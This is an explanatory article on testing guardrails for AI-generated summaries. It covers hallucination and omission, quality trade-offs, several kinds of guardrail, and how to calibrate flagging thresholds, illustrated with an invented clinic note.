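# Testing whether a guardrail on AI-generated summaries reduces harm without lowering quality

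## Guardrails, errors and quality in generated summaries

A guardrail on AI-generated summaries is a measure meant to make one kind of harmful output rarer, such as an invented diagnosis in the summary of a medical record. It may be an extra line in the model's instructions, a program that checks the finished text, or a warning beside a doubtful sentence. Testing a guardrail means checking both whether the error has become rarer and whether the summaries are still as good as they were. Quality matters here because a system can make fewer errors by writing less, copying more, making only general statements or producing nothing.

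### How a language model writes a summary

A large language model is a neural network, often with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on very large collections of text. *Safeguarding large language models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrail methods, divides the training into stages. Pre-training gives the model a general command of language, and adaptation tuning then trains it to follow instructions and behave acceptably.

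To get a summary, a system gives the model the source document and an instruction. The instruction can be as plain as "Summarize the above conversation", the single line that *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) used to compare 28 models on 1,800 conversations. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The system picks one and adds it to the text, and both steps repeat on the longer text until the system picks a token that marks the end.

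Nothing in this loop checks the growing summary against the source. The source affects every probability, so most of the output is right. But a phrase that fits the document's style and has no basis in the document can still be the most likely continuation.

### One note and two summaries

Suppose a clinic's system has to summarise this invented note for the doctor on the next shift:

> Mrs Okafor, 71, came in on Monday with her daughter. She has had a dry cough for three weeks. Her chest X-ray is clear. Dr Lind has stopped her ramipril, a blood-pressure drug, and started losartan instead. The daughter asked about parking. Mrs Okafor is allergic to penicillin. She should return in four weeks.

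The doctor needs six facts from it: the three-week cough, the clear X-ray, the stopped ramipril, the new losartan, the allergy and the return visit. A good summary might read, "Three weeks of dry cough, X-ray clear. Dr Lind has switched Mrs Okafor from ramipril to losartan. Penicillin allergy. Review in four weeks." A faulty one might read, "Mrs Okafor has had a dry cough for three weeks. Her chest X-ray is clear. Dr Lind has stopped her ramipril and started an antibiotic. She should return in four weeks."

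The mention of an antibiotic is a hallucination, meaning a statement in a summary that its source does not support. *FineSurE* (2024), which presents a method for scoring summaries with language models, distinguishes hallucinations that distort the source, as a cough of three months would, from those that add something to it, such as the antibiotic. The faulty summary also has two omissions, or missing pieces of important source content: the losartan and the allergy. Parking is not important to this reader, so leaving it out is not an omission, though it might be for a receptionist. Sung, Kandula and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *SAUCE*, their method for scoring summaries of conversations, that importance is subjective.

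Faithfulness is the share of a summary's statements that the source supports. All six statements in the good summary are supported, so it scores 100%, while four of the five in the faulty summary are, so it scores 80%. Coverage, which many researchers call completeness, is the share of the source's important facts that the summary contains. The good summary contains all six facts (100%) and the faulty one contains four (67%). Faithfulness and coverage together make up fidelity, or how well a summary represents its source. The scores depend on the unit of counting. *UniSumEval* (2024), a benchmark for summary evaluation, scores faithfulness by whole sentences, which would give the faulty summary three out of four, or 75%.

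Abstractiveness is how much a summary uses its own wording instead of copying the source. The good summary above rewords the note, while the faulty one copies most of its sentences from it. More often, copied text is safer than reworded text.

### Where a guardrail can act

Dong and colleagues define a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's input or output and determines whether and how to act on it to reduce a risk. Developers use the word more loosely, and a measure against the invented antibiotic could be applied at any of four points.

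The earliest place to apply a guardrail is in the model's instructions. Sung and colleagues, for instance, told OpenAI's GPT-4o to base its summaries only on the conversation provided. Such an instruction takes almost no effort to add, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will comply.

Software can also limit the tokens that the model may produce as it writes. Guidance AI, one of the tools that Dong and colleagues review, lets a developer restrict the output to a fixed pattern. A clinic could limit the medication line to drug names that occur in the note, so the model could not write "antibiotic" there.

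Most guardrails compare the finished summary with its source, then delete or rewrite any unsupported statement, ask for a new version, or block the summary. Guardrails AI, another tool in the survey, responds to a failed check by writing a corrective prompt, sending it to the model and checking the new output. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) instead scores sentences for factual support and selects among them within a length budget.

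The last point at which a guardrail can act is when the summary is shown to the reader. The system leaves the summary unchanged but adds a flag or a warning, and the reader has to correct any errors.

Each of these has its own side effects on the summary. Dong and colleagues leave accuracy off their list of what a guardrail must deliver, reasoning that it is arguably the model's responsibility. That is a reasonable way to divide engineering work, but it means a guardrail can meet its specification while the summaries get worse, unless somebody measures guardrail performance and summary quality together.

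### An error and the harm it does

The targeted error is the kind of fault that a guardrail is meant to reduce, and testers define it before the test. The error lies in how the summary represents its source, but it harms a person only if a reader relies on it. For example, if a summary omits Mrs Okafor's penicillin allergy, no harm results when Dr Lind reads it, because Dr Lind remembers the prescription. But if Mrs Okafor comes back with a chest infection and a night doctor relies on the summary, the doctor could give her penicillin.

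The expected harm from a summary is roughly the chance that it contains an error, times the chance that a reader relies on that error, times the resulting damage. A guardrail that halves the errors therefore halves the harm only if the errors it misses are no worse than the ones it catches and readers keep checking as carefully as before.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno, in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), studied errors in AI summaries and their effects on readers. They took two short animated clips in which a red car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian, and had ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write factual, neutral summaries of at least 300 words. According to SmarterArticles' detailed account of the paper, *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), each of the 20 summaries contained between seven and 21 mistakes, 12 summaries added things that were not in the clip,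 and 19 never mentioned that the car hit anyone. These rates are a poor guide to other systems because the study used only two clips and one prompt, and Zhou and colleagues class Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a small model.

For the second part, 331 people watched one of the clips, came back one or two days later, read a summary of it and took a recognition test with two choices per question. One clip had a stop sign at the junction and the other had a yield sign. Among people whose summary matched the clip, 83.6% picked the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those whose summary named the other sign, which is slightly worse than guessing. Participants still remembered the clip in general, since 96.6% of them knew whether it was day or night.

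*Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (Neuroscience News, 2026) reports that it made no difference whether participants were told that an AI or a person had written the summary. Their trust in AI and familiarity with it made no difference either. This suggests that a general notice that a machine wrote the text, the weakest guardrail on the reader's screen, does little to help. A flag on the sentence about the sign might have worked better, but the experiment compared only statements about who wrote the whole summary.

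The researchers, not the models, introduced the errors in the misleading summaries by editing AI-written text to name the wrong sign. This makes the result clean evidence about one plausible false detail. It is not evidence about omission, the main fault in the first part, because nobody tested how a summary that leaves out the collision affects a reader's memory of it. The effect is not unique to AI, since psychologists produced it in the 1970s with slides of a car accident and misleading information about a road sign.

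Readers of ordinary summaries often have less to check them against than these participants, who had seen the event. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries beside customer reviews, cites earlier work in which people who saw an AI summary in search results were less likely to click the links. People also act on what they read. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes a University of California, San Diego, project in which an AI summary of product reviews made people more likely to buy than reviews by human writers did.

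### Why quality is several things

A faithful summary with full coverage can still be bad. It may put the allergy after the parking question, or run to a page when the doctor has half a minute to read it. Besides fidelity, quality includes relevance, readability, concision and usefulness to a given reader. Usefulness can matter more than the rest. For example, Mrs Okafor's daughter would find the clipped summary above nearly useless.

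Improving one aspect of a summary's quality can worsen another. *CREAM* (2024), on the evaluation of meeting summaries, reports that models which cover more tend to be less concise, and that the right balance depends on the user. Zhou and colleagues found that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, were better at picking out the important facts and more concise than comparable models, but no more faithful. DeepSeek-R1 covered 71.7% of the key facts, against 60.1% for DeepSeek-V3. Yet the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 93.9% for faithfulness, against 95.3% for the plain version. The choice between a reasoning model and a plain one can therefore depend on whether a team measures coverage or hallucinations.

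Zhou and colleagues did not score fluency or coherence, because current models do well on both. That is sensible for comparing models but riskier in a guardrail test, since a checker that cuts a sentence from the middle of a paragraph can spoil the fluency of the model's text.

### Four possible results

A test compares the guarded system with a baseline, which is the same system run on the same source documents without the guardrail. If the testers measure both error and quality, the test has four possible outcomes.

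| | Quality held | Quality fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Targeted error fell** | The guardrail works and is worth keeping if its running cost is acceptable. | The guardrail buys safety with quality. Whether to keep it depends on the price, and a looser setting may lower that price. |
| **Targeted error did not fall** | The guardrail adds cost and delay and brings no benefit. | The guardrail does damage and should go. |

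A claim that quality "held" needs a statistical definition, because a small test can miss a real loss. It can also miss a real drop in errors, so a claim that an error rate "did not fall" needs the same caution.

An error rate alone cannot distinguish the two cells in the top row. A third summary of the clinic note might read, "Mrs Okafor has had a cough for three weeks and will return in four." Both statements are true, so its faithfulness is 100%, the same as the good summary's and higher than the faulty one's. But its coverage is 33%, and the night doctor still does not know about the penicillin.

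Sung and colleagues saw the same pattern in real output. They had GPT-4o summarise telephone conversations in four languages from either accurate English translations or machine translations of automatic transcripts. With the noisy machine versions, the summaries became more generic, and coverage fell by nearly half while faithfulness stayed above 90%. Scores on FENICE, an existing metric that checks only whether the source supports the summary, barely changed. The faithfulness figure is probably too high because the checker was lenient. When it searched whole conversations in a public test set with some doubtful labels, it correctly rejected only 39.7% of unsupported statements at the chosen threshold. The loss of coverage is the more reliable finding. Noise caused it, but a guardrail that pushed a model towards safe generalities would produce the same scores.

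Length has a similar effect. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a length limit cut Llama-70B's unfaithfulness rate from 9.0% to 5.6%, but acknowledges that a shorter summary has fewer tokens in which an error can occur. Under the same limit, the rate for another model, Jais-70B, rose from 15.67% to 18.2%. Copying from the source can also make a system look better than it is. *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021) found that summaries that copy more tend to be more faithful, and that several methods that had beaten their baselines on faithfulness did not consistently beat a simple control system that copied to the same degree.

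Blocking distorts the error rate most. Suppose the baseline summarizes 1,000 notes and 60 of the summaries are faulty, an error rate of 6%. A guardrail then blocks 200 summaries, 40 of them faulty. Of the 800 summaries that reach a reader, 20 are faulty, so the error rate falls to 2.5%. But the guardrail also blocked 160 sound summaries, and an error rate that counts only delivered summaries omits these false alarms.

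A test that can tell these cases apart runs in this order:

1. Define the targeted error, the readers, and what they use the summaries for.
2. Choose a guardrail and list the side effects that its kind tends to have.
3. Set its strictness, using documents that will not appear in the final test.
4. Fix the largest loss of quality that would still be acceptable.
5. Run the baseline and the guarded system on the same new documents.
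6. Count the targeted error in both sets, and count the withheld summaries.
7. Measure faithfulness and coverage in both sets.
8. Ask people to compare the two summaries of each document without telling them which system wrote which.
9. Check the loss of quality against the limit from step 4, and decide whether to keep, loosen or drop the guardrail.

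## How each kind of guardrail changes a summary

A guardrail's side effects depend on how it changes the text. An extra line in the instructions can change every sentence of a summary, including those that were already right. A rule that deletes doubtful claims changes only the sentences it flags, and a warning to the reader changes none. Each kind of guardrail would deal differently with the invented antibiotic in Mrs Okafor's summary.

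### Instructions to be accurate or cautious

An added instruction such as "Include only what the note supports" is more text for the model to condition on. If training has linked such instructions with careful writing, words the note doesn't support, such as "antibiotic", become less probable, so the instruction should reduce hallucinations of every kind. It may also make the prose vaguer or unintentionally change its tone.

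The largest test of such an instruction, Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), found that it made summaries more likely to draw broader conclusions than their sources. The study counted summaries that turned a claim about the patients in a trial into a claim about patients in general, a past-tense result into a general claim in the present tense, or a finding into a recommendation. In one case, an abstract reported that two weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide beat a placebo over 26 weeks in young people, and it specified most of their other treatment. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with type 2 diabetes.

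Peters and Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries from ten models. These comprised 4,300 summaries of 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 600 summaries of full medical articles. Some models received three versions of the request: a plain one, one telling the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one telling it not to introduce any inaccuracies. The step-by-step version made no significant difference. With the accuracy version, the odds of a broadened conclusion were 1.9 times as high as with the plain one (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26).

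Only six of the ten models received the accuracy request. The table shows the share of summaries with at least one generalised conclusion. All the summaries were of the same 100 medical abstracts, and 20% of the abstracts themselves contained such a conclusion.

| Model | Plain request | Accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
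| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

The rate rose for five models, but by very different amounts. DeepSeek's nearly doubled, while the increases of four points for LLaMA 3.3 and six for GPT-4 Turbo are small enough to be chance in a sample of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate fell. A team that uses one model would therefore learn little from the pooled figure of 1.9.

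Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that a request for accuracy might have this effect through a machine version of "ironic rebound", in which people told not to think of something think of it more. They say this remains to be tested. Summary length might also explain the effect. A text counted as generalised if it contained even one broad claim, so a longer summary had more chances to be counted, and the statistical model adjusted for temperature and repeat testing but not for length.

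Peters and Chin-Yee measured only the scope of the summaries' conclusions. They did not measure invented facts, coverage or readability, so the accuracy request could have removed hallucinations from the same summaries that it made too sweeping. They also took the source's own wording as the standard and did not judge whether a broader claim was warranted, so some of the claims they counted as errors may be true.

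All of these models are now old. The closest thing to a replication on newer ones is *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 3.1, GPT-5.4-nano and two open models. The models paraphrased or rewrote 397 sentences of scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports, and the study measured whether each new version sounded more or less certain than the original. Averaged over the tasks, certainty changed in 30% of outputs from GPT-5.4-nano and in 49% from Llama 3.3 70B. Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. Newer models therefore show a distortion similar to the one Peters and Chin-Yee described, but the backfire does not clearly recur, because prompts meant to preserve certainty reduced the distortion without removing it. The two studies used different tasks and measured different outcomes,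 and a sentence can become more certain without becoming broader, so neither settles how an accuracy instruction affects a summary written by a current model.

The two studies also found different effects of temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower at temperature 0, where the system in effect always takes the most probable token, than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found that taking the most probable token consistently increased distortion, mainly by making claims more certain. A developer who lowers the temperature as a precaution therefore can't know in advance whether it will reduce distortion or increase it.

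Belem and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to compare the certainty of each pair, and checked its judgments against those of 129 people. The model matched the group's average view better than a typical individual did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34). The people agreed with each other only weakly, which limits how precise any such measure can be.

Other studies of prompts show how much the conclusion depends on the measure. Jaaouine and King (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation*, gave six models the abstracts of eight papers on yeast under seven prompts, for 336 summaries in all. Some prompts repeated one or two key sentences of the abstract to try to keep the model closer to it. The resulting summaries shared more words with the abstracts, but so did summaries from a control prompt that repeated randomly chosen sentences. Because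 the scores measured only overlap with the abstract, they could have risen because the summaries copied more, and hallucinations may or may not have fallen.

Experts can find more errors in documents even when the automatic scores improve. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* concerns plain-language documents for cancer patients whose cases a panel of specialists has discussed. Prompts that gave the model a style to follow improved the automatic scores for wording, meaning and readability in all eight models. But experts found a critical error in 10 of the 25 documents written with those prompts, and in 5 of 25 written with a bare request. Chance could produce that gap with so few documents, but the expert review gives no sign that the documents improved. People also rated the outputs of different prompting strategies in *No significant differences between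 large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, which concerns a consensus statement on knee rehabilitation. The paper warns that its sample was small and that the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that the strategies are equivalent.

### Guidance by extracted names and facts

A more specific instruction lists the facts the model should use. A separate program first extracts named entities from the source, such as people, organisations, places and dates. The system then adds them to the prompt as a list of important items before the model writes the summary. For the clinic note, the list might contain Mrs Okafor, Dr Lind, Monday, ramipril, losartan and penicillin. Including "losartan" makes the model more likely to use that word and less likely to name an antibiotic instead.

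This should reduce invented and garbled names, but it does much less to prevent errors in how they relate to each other. "Dr Lind has stopped her losartan and started ramipril" contains only names from the list but reverses the change in treatment. The list also doesn't show which items matter, so a summary may include "Monday" unnecessarily. Important content without a name, such as the clear X-ray, may be left out.

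Maheshwari, Taploo and KhudaBukhsh tested the method on 1,500 news articles in *NewsLensAI*, a student abstract at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Besides the usual entities, their list included terms that a word-frequency score marked as distinctive, to catch the names of laws and events. The same model summarised each article once with the list and once without it, and nothing else changed. This paired design is the right one for isolating a guardrail's effect, and many larger studies lack it.

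With the list, LLaMA 3 produced about 60% fewer hallucinated entities. The overlap of entities between article and summary rose from 93.1% to 98.7%. BERTScore, which uses a neural network to estimate how similar two texts are in meaning, rose from 0.80 to 0.88. A classifier detected a shift in political slant between article and summary in 26.7% of cases, down from 41.3%. The published results for the other model, Gemini 1.5, include only summaries made with the list, so only LLaMA 3 can be compared with and without it.

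All of these measures are proxies. The entity scores are close to circular, because the system gives the model a list of names and then counts names. The swapped drugs would barely change the BERTScore. Maheshwari and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work, so their results support the claim that an entity list reduces invented names, but don't show whether anyone would find the guided summaries better to read or more complete.

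### Self-correction and rewriting

With a rewriting guardrail, the model finishes a draft, and then it or another model corrects the text. *Correcting Hallucinations in News Summaries* (Vladika, Soydemir and Matthes, 2025) compares two well-known methods that share the same steps. A language model reads the draft and writes questions to check it, such as "What did Dr Lind prescribe instead of ramipril?" The system looks for evidence on each question, and the model answers from that evidence. The model then rewrites the draft using the answers.

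In Mrs Okafor's case, this could replace "an antibiotic" with "losartan". Faithfulness would rise from 80% to 100%, and coverage from four of the six facts to five. No other guardrail in this section could correct both faults at once in an existing draft. But the penicillin allergy would still be missing, because questions drawn from the draft's own statements don't cover what it leaves out.

The prompt for correcting a summary includes six worked examples of small corrections in RARR (Retrofit Attribution using Research and Revision), but only instructions and no examples in CoVe (Chain-of-Verification). Vladika and colleagues ran both methods with GPT-4o mini on 819 news summaries from a benchmark whose makers had altered names and relations to create errors. The evidence came from the model's memory, one of three search engines or the original article.

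RARR mostly kept the draft's wording, while CoVe rewrote freely and often produced text much longer than the draft. One draft wrongly described biologists using an image from the James Webb Space Telescope. CoVe's versions included long explanations that the telescope is not meant for biological observations, which addressed a mistake the reader had never seen. Another draft was about the arrest of the founder of Ozy Media, a digital start-up. CoVe's version included the arrest, then a statement that there was no news of it, then the resignation of the company's chairman. RARR's version corrected the false adjectives and kept the sentence structure.

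Twenty-five people rated the overall quality of ten examples from each method. On a scale where 1 is the highest score, RARR averaged 0.68 and CoVe 0.54. The preference fits the examples, but ten stories is a small sample. The ratings also combined factuality with relevance, so they don't separate the effect of CoVe's length from that of its remaining errors. The published comparison measures the repaired summaries against human-written ones and each other, but not against the original faulty drafts, so it tests the two guardrails without a baseline.

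The choice of evidence matters as much as the method. When RARR used the original article as evidence, an automatic test gave its output an average 19% probability of contradicting the human-written summary. When it used snippets from Bing, the best search engine for RARR overall, the average was 35%. Web searches can also add facts that are true but have no basis in the source document, which are hallucinations in the sense used here. A guardrail for summaries of clinical notes should therefore check the summaries against the notes.

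A second design scores each draft for quality and rewrites it only if a score is too low. In *LLM-ReSum* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an LLM judge marks each draft from 1 to 5 for clarity, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, with a short reason for each mark. If every mark is at least 4, the system delivers the draft. If any is lower, the model uses the marks, the reasons and the source to write a new version, for up to three rounds. If no version passes, the system delivers the one whose worst mark is highest. Because the judge marks coverage, this design can catch an allergy missing from the draft, which questions about the draft's own claims would not.

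Across whole datasets of news, scientific papers and patents, average scores rose by at most 0.5%, because most drafts already scored above 4 and needed little repair. Poor drafts improved much more. Among them, accuracy on CNN stories rose 33%, from 3.20 to 4.25, and coverage on Daily Mail stories rose 39%, from 3.00 to 4.17. These two percentages are the paper's headline figures.

Two things inflate those gains. First, the same judge scores the drafts, criticizes them and decides when the rewriting stops, so the loop runs until a draft meets the judge's standard, whether or not it would satisfy a reader. Second, drafts chosen for their low scores include some that the judge scored too harshly, and these would tend to score higher on a second reading even if they hadn't improved. The groups may also be tiny. Averages for the poor scientific summaries are exact halves and thirds, as they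 would be if each group held two or three texts.

The human comparison is better evidence. Raters saw the first and refined summaries of 90 documents in random order, without knowing which was which, and could call them equal. They preferred the refined version 89% of the time overall and 97% of the time for coverage, but 62% for accuracy and 46% for clarity. So the rewriting mainly restored missing content. It did less for accuracy, which most guardrails of this kind are meant to improve, and it may have made some texts harder to read. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that too much refinement can add needless complexity. Their paper reports three raters in the description of the method but 29 in the table of results. The strong human preference is also hard to reconcile with marks that barely changed, unless the raters mainly saw drafts that the loop had rewritten. In that case, the 89% figure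 applies to the rewrites and is a poor guide to the average summary that the system would deliver.

### Deleting doubtful claims

Like a rewriting guardrail, a deletion guardrail splits the finished summary into sentences or single statements and compares each with the source, but it removes those that score too low for support instead of rewriting them. Because it adds no text, it cannot introduce a new fact, although cutting a qualification can change the meaning of what remains.

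When a guardrail deletes an unsupported claim, the loss of coverage depends on how much surrounding text it also deletes. In the sentence "Dr Lind has stopped her ramipril and started an antibiotic", the claim about the antibiotic is unsupported. Deleting the whole sentence brings faithfulness to 100%, but it also removes the fact that ramipril was stopped, which the night doctor needs, so coverage falls from 67% to 50%. Deleting only the last four words leaves coverage at 67%. Smaller deletions preserve more, but they require the system to repair the grammar, and a summary with several of them can read as disjointed.

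A checker that wrongly rejects even a small share of sound statements can delete many of them, because they far outnumber faulty ones. Suppose 100 statements include 10 that the source does not support, and a checker catches 80% of these and wrongly rejects 10% of the rest. It deletes 8 faulty statements and 9 sound ones. Faithfulness rises from 90% to about 98%, but that score doesn't reflect the loss of a tenth of the correct content.

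*SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of this kind in a related task, answering doctors' questions from hospital guidelines. Its systems selected sentences from the guideline itself and passed them to the reader, rather than deleting sentences from a draft. One prompt, called Safety, asked the model for the smallest set of sentences that answers the question, with a label for each, such as "safety critical". Another, called Lines, gave the model the guideline with numbered lines and asked for the numbers of the relevant ones, so that a program could copy them exactly. A third asked the model to copy the relevant text itself.

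On 96 questions about acute care, with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, 74% of the words in the Safety answers also occurred in the reference answers, against 54% for Lines. This is precision, the share of an answer that belongs there. Recall, the share of the reference answer that the system recovered, went the other way, at 80% for Safety and 94% for Lines. Three clinicians among the paper's authors then compared the answers with the guidelines:

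| Clinicians' verdict on 96 answers | Safety | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Very relevant | 85.4% | 69.8% |
| Just the right amount of content | 51.0% | 62.5% |
| Major omission | 16.7% | 0% |
| Major addition | 1.0% | 6.2% |

One Safety answer about treating pericarditis (inflammation around the heart) left out the follow-up with a cardiologist and the stomach-protecting drug that the guideline pairs with the treatment.

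It is less clear that the emphasis on safety caused the omissions. With the Safety prompt, the model was told to select as little text as possible, and its answers averaged 45 words. With the Lines prompt, it was told to select as much as possible and to include a line when unsure, and its answers averaged 109 words. Plain copying, where the model was also told to use as little text as possible, produced answers as short as the Safety ones, with slightly better precision (79%) and recall (83%), though the clinicians did not review them. So the safety-oriented approach improved precision, as Ive and colleagues report, when compared with Lines but not with plain copying, and brevity explains most of the pattern. This is still a useful warning for summaries, because anyone who asks for "only what is safe and necessary" is also asking for brevity.

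### Blocking the summary

A blocking guardrail runs the same kind of check but acts on the whole summary. If any statement fails, or an overall score falls below a threshold, the system withholds the summary and shows a notice or the source document. The night doctor would not see Mrs Okafor's faulty summary and would read the note instead, which is quick because it has only seven sentences. If the source were a 200-page hospital record, the doctor might have no practical substitute for the summary.

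A guardrail that blocks some summaries leaves the wording, coverage and style of the rest unchanged. The average quality of the summaries shown may even rise, because blocking removes the ones that were hardest to write well. But the people who would have read the blocked summaries get none, and a tester has to find out what they did instead.

Blocking also affects long summaries most. If a checker wrongly rejects 2% of sound sentences, and its mistakes are independent, it will block about 10% of flawless five-sentence summaries (1 − 0.98⁵) and 33% of flawless 20-sentence ones. Long summaries tend to come from long documents, so the readers who would benefit most from a summary would lose one most often. A system can reduce this loss by generating a new draft when one is rejected, but this adds delay. It also favours short, cautious drafts over full ones, because the system uses the first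 draft that the checker accepts.

### Flagging for a human

A flag on a doubtful sentence can link to the relevant part of the source. The night doctor sees "started an antibiotic" highlighted, opens the note and finds that the drug was losartan. On the 100 statements above, the same checker would raise 17 flags. A reader who checked every one would correct 8 errors and keep the 9 accurate statements that deletion would have removed.

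Readers spend time checking these flags, and more than half are false alarms. People who see many false alarms may stop checking. Two errors have no flag, so readers who assume that unflagged text has been verified may trust those errors more than they would without flags. Flags help only to the extent that the scores behind them are calibrated, meaning that sentences marked as 30% likely to be wrong are wrong about 30% of the time.

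Omissions are harder to flag because there is no sentence to highlight. To catch the missing penicillin allergy, the system would have to check whether facts in the note appear in the summary, then add a separate notice, such as "The note mentions an allergy that the summary does not". That notice would also be generated text and could be wrong.

Flags do not change the words of a summary, so its faithfulness and coverage scores will be the same with and without them. Flags affect only what readers believe and do, so a test has to measure that.

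The table sets out what to look for with each kind of guardrail.

| Guardrail | Error it should lower | Expected side effect | Measure that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to be accurate or cautious | Any unsupported statement | Claims that are broader, vaguer or more certain than the source | Claim-by-claim comparison of scope and certainty with the source |
| List of extracted names and facts | Invented or garbled names | Right names in wrong relations; trivial names in place of important facts | Faithfulness of whole statements; coverage of important facts |
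| Self-correction and rewriting | Errors that the checking questions or the judge can find | Added length, changed style, facts from outside the source | Length; support in the source for added statements; blind human ratings of clarity |
| Deletion of doubtful claims | Unsupported statements in the finished text | Loss of true content; broken flow | Coverage; share of sound statements deleted; human ratings of fluency |
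| Blocking | Faulty summaries that reach a reader | Missing summaries, especially of long documents | Withheld summaries by document length; false alarms among them |
| Flagging for a human | Reliance on errors | Extra reading time, ignored flags, misplaced trust in unflagged text | Time per summary; errors that readers accept with and without flags |

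## Setting how strict the guardrail is

A guardrail that deletes, blocks or flags text needs a rule for when to act. In most designs a checker scores how well the source supports each sentence, and the guardrail acts on every sentence that scores at or below a threshold. A higher threshold makes the guardrail stricter, so it misses fewer errors but raises more false alarms.

### Missed errors and false alarms

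Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a guardrail for medical summaries that leaves the text unchanged and flags doubtful sentences for a clinician. They published every score for one 33-sentence summary about a man with heart failure. By their labels, two of its sentences were hallucinations. The checker gave 0.10 to an instruction to monitor his blood pressure and 0.50 to a statement that a nurse would review his medicines. It also gave low scores to four sound sentences, including a score of 0 for one about a follow-up appointment. The scores show what different thresholds would have done:

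| Threshold | Sentences flagged | Hallucinations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 of 2 | 1 |
| 0.10 | 3 | 1 of 2 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 2 of 2 | 4 |
| 1.00 | 33 | 2 of 2 | 31 |

The checker scored all four sound sentences no higher than the statement about the nurse, so any threshold that catches both hallucinations also raises the four false alarms. Only better scores could avoid this. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of scores affects a monitor that looks for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. With the false-alarm rate set near 30%, the monitor caught more than 90% of the wrong solutions using scores from a separate checking model, and about half using scores based on the writing model's own token probabilities.

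The scores also have to be spread out for changes in the threshold to have much effect. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a content-moderation model that reasons before it gives a verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were very close to 0 or 1, so moving the threshold between those values changes almost nothing. When the permitted false-alarm rate was 1%, the model kept only about a tenth of its recall for harmful items. An LLM judge that answers "supported" or "unsupported" once per sentence would have the same problem.

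### Separate documents for setting and testing

Calibrating a threshold means using documents with labelled errors to choose one that meets a target rate of missed errors or false alarms. The developer can't then use the same documents to measure how well the threshold works. If they try 100 thresholds and keep the best one, its result on those documents is partly luck, which won't carry over to new documents.

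Bedi and colleagues therefore calibrated their thresholds on 70% of their documents and tested them on the other 30%. They repeated this with 100 random splits and set new thresholds each time. On four of the five datasets, each split had 350 calibration documents and 150 test documents. On the fifth, each split had 86 calibration documents and 37 test documents.

Each model also needs its own threshold. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compares six models that decide when a software assistant should offer a hint. The threshold that produced false alarms 2% of the time differed more than threefold across the models. When one model ran at another's threshold, its F1, a 100-point score that combines recall with precision, fell by 28 points. A team that upgrades its checker therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the new model is better.

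### How CARE sets its thresholds

In the main experiments, Llama 3.3 70B wrote the summaries and GPT-5 marked each summary sentence as supported or unsupported. For each source sentence, GPT-5 also marked whether it was important, using a human-written summary as a guide, and whether the generated summary covered it. These labels serve as the ground truth during calibration.

In use, a cheaper LLM judge, GPT-5-mini, grades each summary sentence five times as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). CARE averages the five grades, which gives 11 possible scores instead of three. The calibration works even if the scores aren't accurate probabilities.

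For hallucinations, a calibration document counts as a failure if its summary contains at least one hallucination without a flag. CARE chooses the lowest threshold that satisfies this rule:

(failures + 1) ÷ (calibration documents + 1) ≤ target

With 350 documents and a target of 15%, at most 51 documents can contain a missed hallucination. Fifty-one failures give (51 + 1)/(350 + 1), or 14.8%, while 52 give 15.1%, which is too high. With 86 documents, the limit is 12 failures. With only five documents, even zero failures would give 1/6, or 16.7%, so no threshold could pass on the evidence of the documents alone.

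The added one counts the next document, whose errors nobody has labelled, as a failure. If that document comes from the same population as the calibration documents, it is no more likely to fail than any of them, so its chance of failing is at most the failure rate of the whole group. This limit holds on average over the calibration sets the team might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still produce a threshold that is too lax. Schirmer and colleagues describe a stricter method that meets the target with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. It usually needs more labelled documents and is more cautious.

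The simple rule works only if a stricter setting can never make the outcome worse. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the rule, shows that without this condition the true error rate can exceed the target by any amount. Flagging meets the condition because raising the threshold only adds flags. A rewriting guardrail might not meet it, because a stricter setting triggers more rewrites and any rewrite can introduce a new error.

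CARE handles omissions separately by showing the reader source sentences that the summary may have missed. It lists a sentence if the judge scores it high enough both for importance and for being absent from the summary. For Mrs Okafor, the penicillin allergy should pass both tests and the question about parking should fail the first. The target applies to the average share of a document's omissions that CARE fails to list.

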